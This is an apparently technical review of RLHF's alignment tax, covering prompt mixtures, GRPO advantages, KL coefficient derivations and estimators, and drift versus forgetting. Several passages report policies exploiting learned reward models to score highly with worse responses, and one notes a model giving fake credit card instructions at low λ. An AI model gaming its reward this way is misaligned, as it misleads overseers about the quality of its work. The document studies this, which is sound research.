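For the last step they collected 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 coding prompts, pooled them with UltraFeedback's 60,908 prompts, and drew a random 60,908 from the pool. About 40% of the new set came from the added prompts. The average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models they tried. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose with two of them and fell with the other two, never by more than 1.5 points. Using every prompt in the pool didn't help either.

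Their explanation is that UltraFeedback was already diverse, so the added prompts mainly displaced other useful ones. If so, the experiment compares two broad prompt sets and doesn't show how a narrow one would have performed.

The scores by category show a further problem. All the RL runs below used the same 70-billion-parameter reward model, and "mixed" means the prompt set with extra maths and coding prompts. The 8B model is Llama 3 after SFT on Tülu 2's data.

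| Category | 13B SFT | 13B UltraFeedback | 13B mixed | 8B SFT | 8B UltraFeedback | 8B mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 40.6 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
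| Following instructions | 44.2 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 53.0 |

With UltraFeedback's prompts, the 13B model lost nothing in any category, so there was no alignment tax for the mixed prompts to reduce. The 8B model lost 1.4 points in coding with UltraFeedback's prompts and 8.2 with the mixed prompts. Its reasoning score ended 18 points below the SFT model's, even though the new prompts were about maths and code.

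Ivison and colleagues say only that mixed prompts didn't improve performance in this case either, but a 20-point gap between two prompt sets deserves more attention. They reused the 13B model's training settings for the 8B model, so the run may have gone wrong. The policy may also have learned to produce maths and coding answers that the reward model scored too highly.

Another of their experiments makes the second explanation plausible. They trained on 20,000 prompts at a time, taken from GSM8K's own training questions, from assorted maths datasets, or at random from UltraFeedback. With GSM8K's questions and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to as much as 62%. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both sets of maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's. They suspect that this reward model judged unfamiliar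 prompts poorly. Adding prompts for a skill can only protect it if the reward model recognises good work on them. (They scored these runs on GSM8K alone, so the experiment doesn't show what narrow maths training did to other skills.)

### Performance on new prompts

Developers don't need to train on every kind of prompt if training on some improves a model's behaviour on quite different ones. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared how well SFT and RLHF carry over to new inputs. They used models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and GPT-4 judged whether a response beat a reference answer.

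Their summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and then tested on news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, but performance fell by about the same amount for each method on the articles, so RLHF kept its lead without generalising any better. The reward model still worked well on news, with its accuracy at predicting human choices falling only from 75.8% to 71.6%. By contrast, the reward model in the GSM8K experiment was weak. News summaries are presumably closer to Reddit summaries than maths answers are to general chat.

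Kirk and colleagues tested the instruction-following models on two new datasets. On AlpacaEval, a collection of requests from other datasets, RLHF and SFT again had similar drops in performance, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 points. RLHF generalised much better than SFT on the harder set, which contained instructions with several steps that build on one another. They describe the results as mixed after accounting for each method's performance on familiar inputs. RLHF also reduced the variety of summaries for a given post, and a larger KL coefficient didn't restore it.

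These experiments hold the prompts fixed and change the training method, so they can't show what more diverse prompts would add. They also measure whether a newly trained skill transfers, not whether the model keeps its existing skills. A model could summarise news well after training on Reddit posts and still have become worse at arithmetic.

Two theoretical papers suggest that coverage matters more than the number of prompts. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward is linear in a response's features and prove a bound on the policy's generalisation error. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof requires "feature coverage", roughly meaning that the training data must exercise the features that matter.

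*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about SFT in a simplified model with K ways of answering. In this model, SFT generalises to unfamiliar problems if each method they require had a probability of at least 1/log K in training, which is about 14% for K = 1,000 with natural logarithms. The exact figure means little outside the model, but it shows that a few examples of a method may not be enough for SFT to generalise.

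### Selecting prompts by difficulty

Many recent models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's learned estimate of how good a response should be with a comparison inside a group. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage, the number that determines how strongly the update favours it, is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

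Suppose a prompt has eight responses, each given a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If seven pass and one fails, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, so the update strongly penalizes the failed response. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt gives no reward signal.

When each response passes independently with probability p, the chance that all eight agree is

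p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

At p = 0.5, about 0.8% of groups give no signal, compared with 66% at p = 0.95. The prompts most relevant to the alignment tax cover things the model can already do, so they usually give no signal.

Such prompts can still protect a skill. A KL term, if the loss includes one, pulls the policy back towards the reference model's answers even when all eight rewards agree. Without a KL term, the prompts provide a training signal again once the skill decays. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.8, the chance that all eight rewards agree drops to 17%, so training again favours correct answers over wrong ones in most groups.

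Developers often give up the first kind of protection. Phan and colleagues note that recent methods for training reasoning models often weaken or remove the KL term. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a training method that drops groups with identical rewards and fills the batch with groups whose rewards differ. This uses each batch efficiently, but a dropped group can't contribute a KL term either.

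Easy prompts create a different problem when the reward is learned. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. They had a million prompts and collected five million more (one caption gives six million), mainly in mathematics, coding, following instructions and creative writing. On their first test set, the run with all the prompts and the run with the original million both scored 37.7 overall, and none of the eight skill scores differed by more than 1.5 points.

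The reward models explain part of the failure. One of them compared each response with a reference answer and gave 0.5 for a tie, so a higher score should have meant that the response was better than the reference. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and had exploited the reward model. The problem was more severe at higher scores.

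Their remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and adds them to the original million. They first normalised the scores within each subject, because some subjects score higher than others. On a harder test set, this raised the larger model's average from 34.0 to 35.1. Putting coding and maths prompts early in training raised it further, to 35.4. In ablations with the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts did worse than keeping 10%.

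The extra five million prompts covered much the same subjects as the first million, so the result is evidence against adding similar prompts, and weaker evidence about adding new kinds of task. It also can't show whether the selected prompts reduced the alignment tax, because Shen and colleagues compared RL runs with each other, not with the model before RL. Their method may work partly because the original million prompts stayed in the training data. A developer who kept only hard prompts would remove most of the prompts that help preserve existing skills.

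### Narrow training and mixed training

The clearest case for mixing general data into training comes from models that interpret images. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for reasoning alone, and its score on a perception task fell by 7%. After about 100 iterations, the model scored lower than it had before training. When they mixed in general data, the score rose to 2% above the starting point.

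Their method, RECAP, also adjusts how much weight each objective gets. It computes the ratio c of an objective's recent average loss to its current one, adds a measure i of how much the loss fluctuates, and sets the weight in proportion to exp((c + i)/T). An objective therefore gets more weight while it is still improving or unstable than after it has levelled off. With the default T = 5, the adjustment can be slight. An objective with c = 1.5 and i = 0.2 gets only 15% more weight than one with c = 1 and i = 0. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including the general data rather than from adjusting the weights.

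*Olmo 3* describes RL on text models with about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, following instructions and general chat. Its developers chose this mixture to improve reasoning while keeping the model useful in general, but some scores still fell. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, RL raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.8 to 77.8, but lowered the score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, from 48.6 to 46.2. The score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, fell from 24.7 to 23.7.

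The same developers tested SFT mixtures one ingredient at a time, starting with 100,000 reasoning examples and adding up to 100,000 of another kind:

| SFT data | Average | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| + multilingual examples | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.5 |
| + chat | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
| + instructions with precise constraints | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
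| + safety | 40.9 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| + a mixed set of verified problems | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 |

Every addition to the data raised the average score, but four of the five lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, one of them by more than 10 points. The reasoning examples, including those about code, stayed in the data each time. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the smaller drops could be due to chance, but more diverse data doesn't protect every skill.

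Including a small share of training data for an existing skill can preserve that skill during fine-tuning. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) describes a small model that could tell whether one sentence follows from another with 81% accuracy. Fine-tuning on maths alone cut this to 16.5%. When one in sixteen training examples came from the sentence task, accuracy was 83.8%, and the maths score was 11.7%, compared with 12.0% after training on maths alone. The experiment used SFT rather than RLHF, and the skill that survived was the one included in the training mix.

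Other experiments suggest that RL can preserve old skills without diverse prompts. *RL's Razor* (2025), the source of the KL result described by Lambert, trained models on one new task at a time with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. RL forgot much less than SFT did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same across several tasks and model families, and attributed it mainly to RL training on the model's own responses. These results are hard to reconcile with the 7% loss on the perception task. Phan and colleagues warn about prolonged training without regularisation, so the length of training could explain part of the difference, as could the type of model. None of these experiments used a reward learned from human preferences, which is easier to exploit than an automatic check.

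### The missing experiment

Of these studies, only the one by Ivison and colleagues changes the RL prompts while keeping the learned reward fixed and compares the resulting models with the SFT model on skills outside the added subjects. Its weakness is that both prompt sets were broad. RECAP changes more than the prompts, because its general data come with their own rewards and losses. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* measures forgetting on benchmarks separate from the training data, but varies which preference pairs the model learns from.

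A direct test would start several RL runs from the same SFT model, with the same reward model, KL coefficient and number of updates. One run would use a narrow set of prompts, and another an equally large set covering many tasks and formats. Each would need a few repeats, since a single odd run like the 8B one could otherwise determine the result. The benchmarks would have to test skills missing from both sets, such as translation and reading comprehension, with and without worked examples. A further run could add translation prompts to the broad set. If translation recovered only in that run, developers would have to know in advance which skills they wanted to keep.

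## What does the KL coefficient control, and how is it set?

The KL coefficient β sets how much expected reward the policy must gain to justify moving further from the reference model. At β = 0.1, a change that increases the KL divergence from the reference model by one nat must raise the expected reward by at least 0.1. If the policy could be any distribution, the best one for a given β would have an exact formula, which makes the coefficient's effect easier to see.

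### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Lambert finds the maximum in his textbook by rearranging this expression. Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise. Because r(y)/β equals log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

Σ π(y) × log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

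The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't usually sum to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide each term by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

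Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by e^(score/β) gives 0.5, 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.33, gives the second row below.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
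|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Lowering β raises the expected reward, but each gain takes more drift than the one before. The first 0.26 nats add 0.50 points of reward, while the last 1.38 nats add 0.44. The drift levels off at log 10, or 2.30 nats, because the policy ends up always giving response C, which the reference model gives one time in ten.

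The formula also shows that, on a training prompt, the exact solution changes the odds of one response relative to another only if their rewards differ.

Real training only approximates this solution. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, and at that value a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. The exact solution would give the highest-scoring response to every prompt almost without exception, and InstructGPT's training presumably stopped well short of that. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) measured such a gap using a small model and a known reward, which allowed an estimate of the best achievable reward at each level of drift. After two million episodes the policy's reward was still significantly below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.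 The length of training therefore also limits drift, and when β is very small it may do so more than β does.

### The scale of the reward

The reward enters the formula only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If the three responses had scored 0, 10 and 20, the best policy at β = 1 would have been the one in the last row of the table. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

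Copying a value of β from one project to another is risky because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, shifted theirs so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average, but didn't rescale it. If InstructGPT's rewards had a standard deviation of 2 on the reference model's responses, its β of 0.02 would correspond to 0.01 on Ziegler and colleagues' scale. Even within one project, a retrained reward model that gives good and bad responses more widely separated scores will weaken the penalty relative to the reward, although β hasn't changed.

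Response length also affects how much divergence per token a given total represents, because the KL divergence for a response is a sum over its tokens. The policy in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments wrote 24 tokens at a time, so a divergence of 10 nats came to about 0.4 nats per token. InstructGPT's responses could run to 1,000 tokens, and at that length 10 nats would be 0.01 nats per token.

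### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code estimates the KL divergence from responses the policy has just written, because a real model has too many possible responses to compute it exactly. The code runs each response through the policy and the reference model, then compares the probabilities the two models assign to each token. This requires keeping the reference model in memory alongside the policy, which is one reason some developers omit the KL penalty.

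Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined the two most common ways of making the comparison. Let q be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The estimators, added up over the tokens of a response, are

K1 = −log q and K3 = q − 1 − log q.

K1 is the definition of the divergence applied to one sample. K3 adds q − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own samples, so both estimators are right on average. If each of the three responses in the example is a single token and the policy is the one at β = 1, K1 is −0.84 for A, 0.16 for B and 1.16 for C, while K3 is 0.48, 0.01 and 0.47. Weighted by how often the policy gives each response, both average 0.26 nats, the true value. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less and is never negative.

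### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Training uses the gradient of the divergence, the direction in which a change to the weights would increase it fastest, so an accurate estimate of the divergence's size is not enough. Changing the weights alters both how often the policy generates each response and the divergence estimate for any given response. Training code can subtract the penalty from the reward, which captures the first effect, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly, which captures the second. The true gradient is the sum of the two effects.

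InstructGPT subtracted the penalty from the reward at every token, using K1. This ignores how K1 itself changes as the policy is updated, but the gradient is still correct on average because those changes average zero. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so when some rise, others fall, and the changes in their logarithms cancel when weighted by how often the policy gives each response. Putting K1 in the loss instead counts only these changes, so on average it applies no penalty and only adds noise.

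GRPO popularised using K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient is that of a different penalty, the per-token divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The formula for π* doesn't hold for that penalty. In the example with single-token responses, the best policy at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45 instead of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. At β = 0.1 it puts 6% of its probability on A and B combined, compared with almost none under the usual penalty. The same coefficient and rewards can therefore produce different models in two codebases.

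Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with a reward for correct answers:

| Estimator | Where it goes | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

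K1 in the reward produced better models than the other stable version. With β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's were 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on the sciences.

Shah and colleagues attribute the better performance to the correct gradient. When they put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, the model again did better than with K3 in the loss alone. But the two stable versions restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β, and weaker penalties generally gave higher scores in these experiments, so some of the advantage may come from a looser constraint. Comparing them at equal drift, rather than equal β, would separate the two explanations.

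GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by the group's standard deviation, but it doesn't divide a KL penalty in the loss. If half of the responses to a prompt pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the penalty has the same relative weight as a coefficient of 0.5β would without the division. If seven of eight pass, the equivalent coefficient is 0.33β. The penalty is therefore relatively weaker on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right, as long as at least one response in the group fails.

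Large training runs often generate responses with a copy of the policy that is several updates old, to keep processors busy. None of the four combinations then has the correct gradient, but the same two remained stable in Shah and colleagues' tests, including some where training without any penalty was unstable.

### Aiming for a fixed amount of drift

Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the distance in advance and let β vary. At each step t, their controller measures the current divergence and computes a relative error, clipped to stay between −0.2 and 0.2:

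e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ).

It then updates the coefficient:

β_(t+1) = β_t × (1 + 0.1 e_t).

In the paper, the target was 10 nats for a model trained to write cheerful continuations of stories and 6 nats for one trained to write vividly descriptive continuations. With the 10-nat target, a policy at 9 nats has an error of −0.1, so β falls by 1%. At 15 nats the error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. That is the most β can change in one step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

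A target in nats is useful because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. If someone multiplies the rewards by ten, the controller raises β until the drift returns to the target. But someone still has to pick the target, and a sensible value for 24-token continuations doesn't help much in choosing a target for long answers.

The controller can also overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which proposes an alternative to PPO, reports a PPO run whose controller started at β = 0.05. The reward began to drop partway through because the policy had moved so far that the penalty dominated the reward. The controller's update rule could cause this. While the drift stays more than 20% above target, β grows by 2% a step, which multiplies it by about seven in 100 steps, and it can fall by only about 2% a step once the policy returns.

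Some researchers combine a controller for β with a hard limit on KL divergence. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried starting values of β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that finished more than 20 nats from the original model. The paper reports that larger divergences were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

### Fixed values

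Most developers have since gone back to a constant coefficient. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that the maintainers of TRL, a widely used training library, have deleted its adaptive controller. As of August 2026, the open-source library open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05 and puts the penalty in the loss. The settings below differ in reward scale, response length and where the penalty is applied, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

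| Source | Task | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful continuations | β adjusted to reach 10 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of news articles | β = 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | β = 0.03 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT's customer prompts | β = 0.02 |
| Shah and colleagues | Maths, fresh responses | β from 0.05 to 1 |
| Shah and colleagues | Arithmetic puzzles, older responses | β = 0.005 |
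| Lambert, on open-instruct | General library setting | β = 0.05 |

Many recent recipes set β to zero. According to Lambert's lecture, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up RL, and the recipe for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has no reference model. He gives two reasons for the trend. First, policies exploit automatic checks much less than they exploit reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. Second, when a model takes dozens of steps with tools, the most pressing source of instability is the gap between the policy being updated and the slightly different version that generated the responses. Newer methods limit that gap instead of the distance from the starting model.

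The KL divergence can still be measured when the penalty is removed. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes with β = 0 in which the KL rises and then fluctuates while the reward increases, and he considers this pattern healthy. He says a very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

### The reference model

The penalty preserves the reference model's weaknesses as well as its abilities. Ouyang and colleagues used an SFT model as InstructGPT's reference, so if SFT had made that model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, a higher β would have held the policy near the lower level. Using GPT-3 as the reference would have avoided this, but the penalty would then have pulled the policy back towards continuing text instead of answering requests.

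The choice also affects how far developers can trust the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones that raters compared. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses this mathematically for users whose preferences differ. It defines distortion as the ratio between the best achievable average benefit to users and the benefit from the RLHF policy. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to B, a bound on the log ratio between the distribution that produced the compared responses and the reference model. B is 2.3 if no response is more than ten times as likely under one as under the other. The result concerns users' satisfaction and assumes clipped rewards, so it isn't direct evidence about lost skills, but it supports collecting comparisons of the reference model's own responses.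 Ouyang and colleagues came close to doing so, since most of their comparisons used responses from supervised models. Developers who use a public preference dataset with responses from other models are probably further from meeting this condition.

During training, developers can also replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The measured divergence then drops to zero, and the policy can move away again from its new starting point. Shah and colleagues, citing work by Bartoldson and colleagues, say that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

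The formula for π* suggests why. After one round of training to the exact solution and a reset of the reference, a second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β). Two rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the three-response example, the policy after the second round would be only 0.21 nats from the new reference but 0.92 nats from the original model. Anyone who uses resets and wants to preserve old skills therefore also needs to measure drift from the original model.

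### Choosing the strength after training

Trying several values of β normally means training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to explore other values with a single trained model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y)/β = log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + log Z,

so the trained model and the reference model together contain the reward, apart from a constant. Raising the ratio π*/π_ref to a power λ and multiplying it by π_ref yields, after rescaling, the policy that training with β/λ would have produced. With the β = 1 policy from the example and λ = 2, this gives 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61, exactly the β = 0.5 row.

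A real model writes one token at a time, so Liu and colleagues apply the idea to each token. Both models compute their logits, the raw scores that they turn into probabilities for the next token, and the method draws the token from

softmax( λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits ).

At λ = 0 the mixed model is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the trained one. Values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker KL penalty than training used. Mixing token by token is an approximation because it ignores how good the rest of the response is likely to be, but Liu and colleagues report that the mixed models behaved much like retrained ones.

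An example with Zephyr-7B illustrates the effect, using a request for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 it declined to endorse crime but offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it strongly advised against making one. By λ = 10 the warning was becoming less coherent.

A developer worried about the alignment tax can use this method to run the same benchmarks at several values of λ and see where a skill starts to decline, without training a model for each value. Generating text this way takes twice the time and memory, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those.

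### Prompts outside the training set

The KL that developers log is an average over the training prompts. Suppose 1% of the prompts ask for a translation, and the policy has drifted 20 nats on those and 1 nat on everything else. The logged value would be 1.19 nats. With no translation prompts in the training set, it would be 1 nat, however much the policy's translations had changed.

The derivation of π* also doesn't cover prompts outside the training set, because it finds the best distribution for each training prompt separately. β affects other prompts only indirectly, by limiting how much the training prompts change the shared weights.

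Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest that this indirect influence can be substantial. But according to the formula in Lambert's textbook, they measured the divergence from the original model to the trained one, the reverse of the usual RLHF penalty. The direction hardly matters for small changes. In the example, the β = 1 policy is 0.26 nats from the reference by the usual measure and 0.24 by the reverse. The β = 0.1 policy, which almost never gives responses A and B, is 2.30 nats away by the usual measure and 11.70 by the reverse. A policy can therefore lose much of the reference model's behavior while the usual measure stays fairly low, even on the training prompts.

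Decoding-time realignment, by contrast, mixes in the reference model's logits on every prompt a user types when λ is below 1, so it can restore some of the old behaviour on translations that the training penalty never covered.

Developers can also check for drift directly by measuring the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This requires only responses and the probabilities that the two models give them, not human ratings or correct answers, so it works for any collection of prompts. The result is harder to interpret than to calculate, because a model that has begun to put a polite sentence before each translation will show a large divergence, as will one that has started to mistranslate. Shah and colleagues measured the divergence from the reference model to the policy on maths and biology questions. It was higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, yet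 the models trained with K1 in the reward scored better on both subjects.

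## Does a stronger KL penalty preserve capability?

A stronger KL penalty did not fully preserve capability in OpenAI's tests during the development of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies with values of β up to 2.0, 100 times their default. They left pretraining text out of the updates, so the penalty was the only safeguard against lost capability. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, even at values of β large enough to sharply reduce reward on held-out prompts.

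### A hundredfold increase in β

At β = 2.0, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds under the best policy by only 1.65, compared with about 5 × 10²¹ at the default. The reference model in these runs was pretrained GPT-3 rather than an SFT model, so a strong penalty pulled the policy back towards continuing requests instead of answering them, which would explain the lost reward.

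The result is also more telling because the reference model was GPT-3, whose scores OpenAI wanted to match. The most likely reason the penalty failed is that it applies only to the training prompts, and few of InstructGPT's prompts were questions about a passage.

SFT may have done some of the damage before RL began, but RL probably did at least some of it too, despite the KL penalty. The published scores for the 1.3B models seem to suggest that SFT was responsible. On few-shot SQuADv2, GPT-3 scored 58.86, the SFT model 46.62 and the PPO model 48.11. But PPO started from a different SFT run, which included some pretraining text, so the SFT model's score may not reflect PPO's starting point. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained 1.3B policies for twice the usual number of episodes, with pretraining text mixed into the RL updates as well. Those policies began above GPT-3 on both DROP and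 SQuADv2 and fell slightly below it during training, so the starting policy apparently still had the skill.

The β experiment covers one small model and two datasets, both of which test answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues say only that a larger β doesn't *fully* undo the losses, so it may have undone some of them. A very strong penalty could also do harm. Training code estimates the penalty from single responses, so the estimate is noisy, and at β = 2 it makes up much of the training signal.

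### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

The main evidence for limiting drift comes from experiments in which models that drifted further forgot more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using SFT or GRPO with various settings. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. A quadratic curve predicting forgetting from the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

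The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a much smaller experiment in the same paper. A three-layer image network first trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then on the digits alone. It could answer with any digit of the same parity as the one shown, so "0", "4" and "8" were all correct for a picture of a 4. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. When they plotted this forgetting against KL divergence, SFT and RL followed the same curve. The R² was 0.96 for the divergence from the original network to the trained one, and 0.93 for the opposite direction, which is the one RLHF penalises. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58.

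Because several answers are correct, the same experiment can change the drift without changing the accuracy. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, whatever the picture shows. These ways of answering when the picture shows an even digit are all perfectly accurate:

| Answer | KL from the starting network (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always "0" | 2.30 |
| "0" or "4", equally often | 1.61 |
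| Any even digit, equally often | 0.69 |

The first two rows correspond to label sets that Shenfeld and colleagues used for SFT. They also calculated which perfectly accurate labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, as in the third row of this example. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the training method stayed the same and only the labels changed, but it comes from a tiny image network.

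### Reducing drift without a larger β

A larger β reduces drift but also lowers reward. In the example above, the network is right half the time before training. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy at β = 1 drifts only 0.11 nats but is still wrong 27% of the time. With the well-chosen labels, the network reaches 100% accuracy and drifts 0.69 nats.

The correlation between drift and forgetting doesn't show that raising β is the best way to reduce either. The method that preserves the most old skill for a given improvement on the new task might be using a different source of training data, or averaging the weights of two models, which Lin and colleagues compared with a KL penalty. We can't settle this from Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs, because none of the RL runs used a KL penalty. Drift varied because the training method and settings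 did. For instance, a high learning rate could increase both drift and forgetting, and adding a penalty might then reduce drift much more than forgetting.

*RL's Razor* cites InstructGPT as a case where a KL penalty reduced forgetting. But when Ouyang and colleagues tested larger penalties in the InstructGPT paper, they found at most a partial effect.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The gains on the new task and the losses elsewhere were similar with and without the penalty, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

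Most of these runs showed hardly any forgetting for a penalty to prevent. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points on Countdown while its average on the other tasks rose by 0.5. But it lost 3.4 points on the other tasks when trained on IFEval, the largest loss that Chen and colleagues report for GRPO at β = 0.05. The penalty may therefore have mattered mainly in runs that were prone to forgetting.

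The penalty was also weak. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the exact solution at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so it would pass almost every time. The comparison shows that a small penalty made little difference in this setting, but it is much weaker evidence about a large one.

The choice between RL and SFT mattered far more than the penalty. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's responses beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time on AlpacaEval, the collection of general requests. The win rate was 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on the same task.

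Chen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to training on the model's own responses, but the responses have to be recent. SFT still caused heavy forgetting when the model had written the responses before training began. It caused little or none when the model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data. A developer can therefore reduce forgetting by training on the model's recent responses, without changing β.

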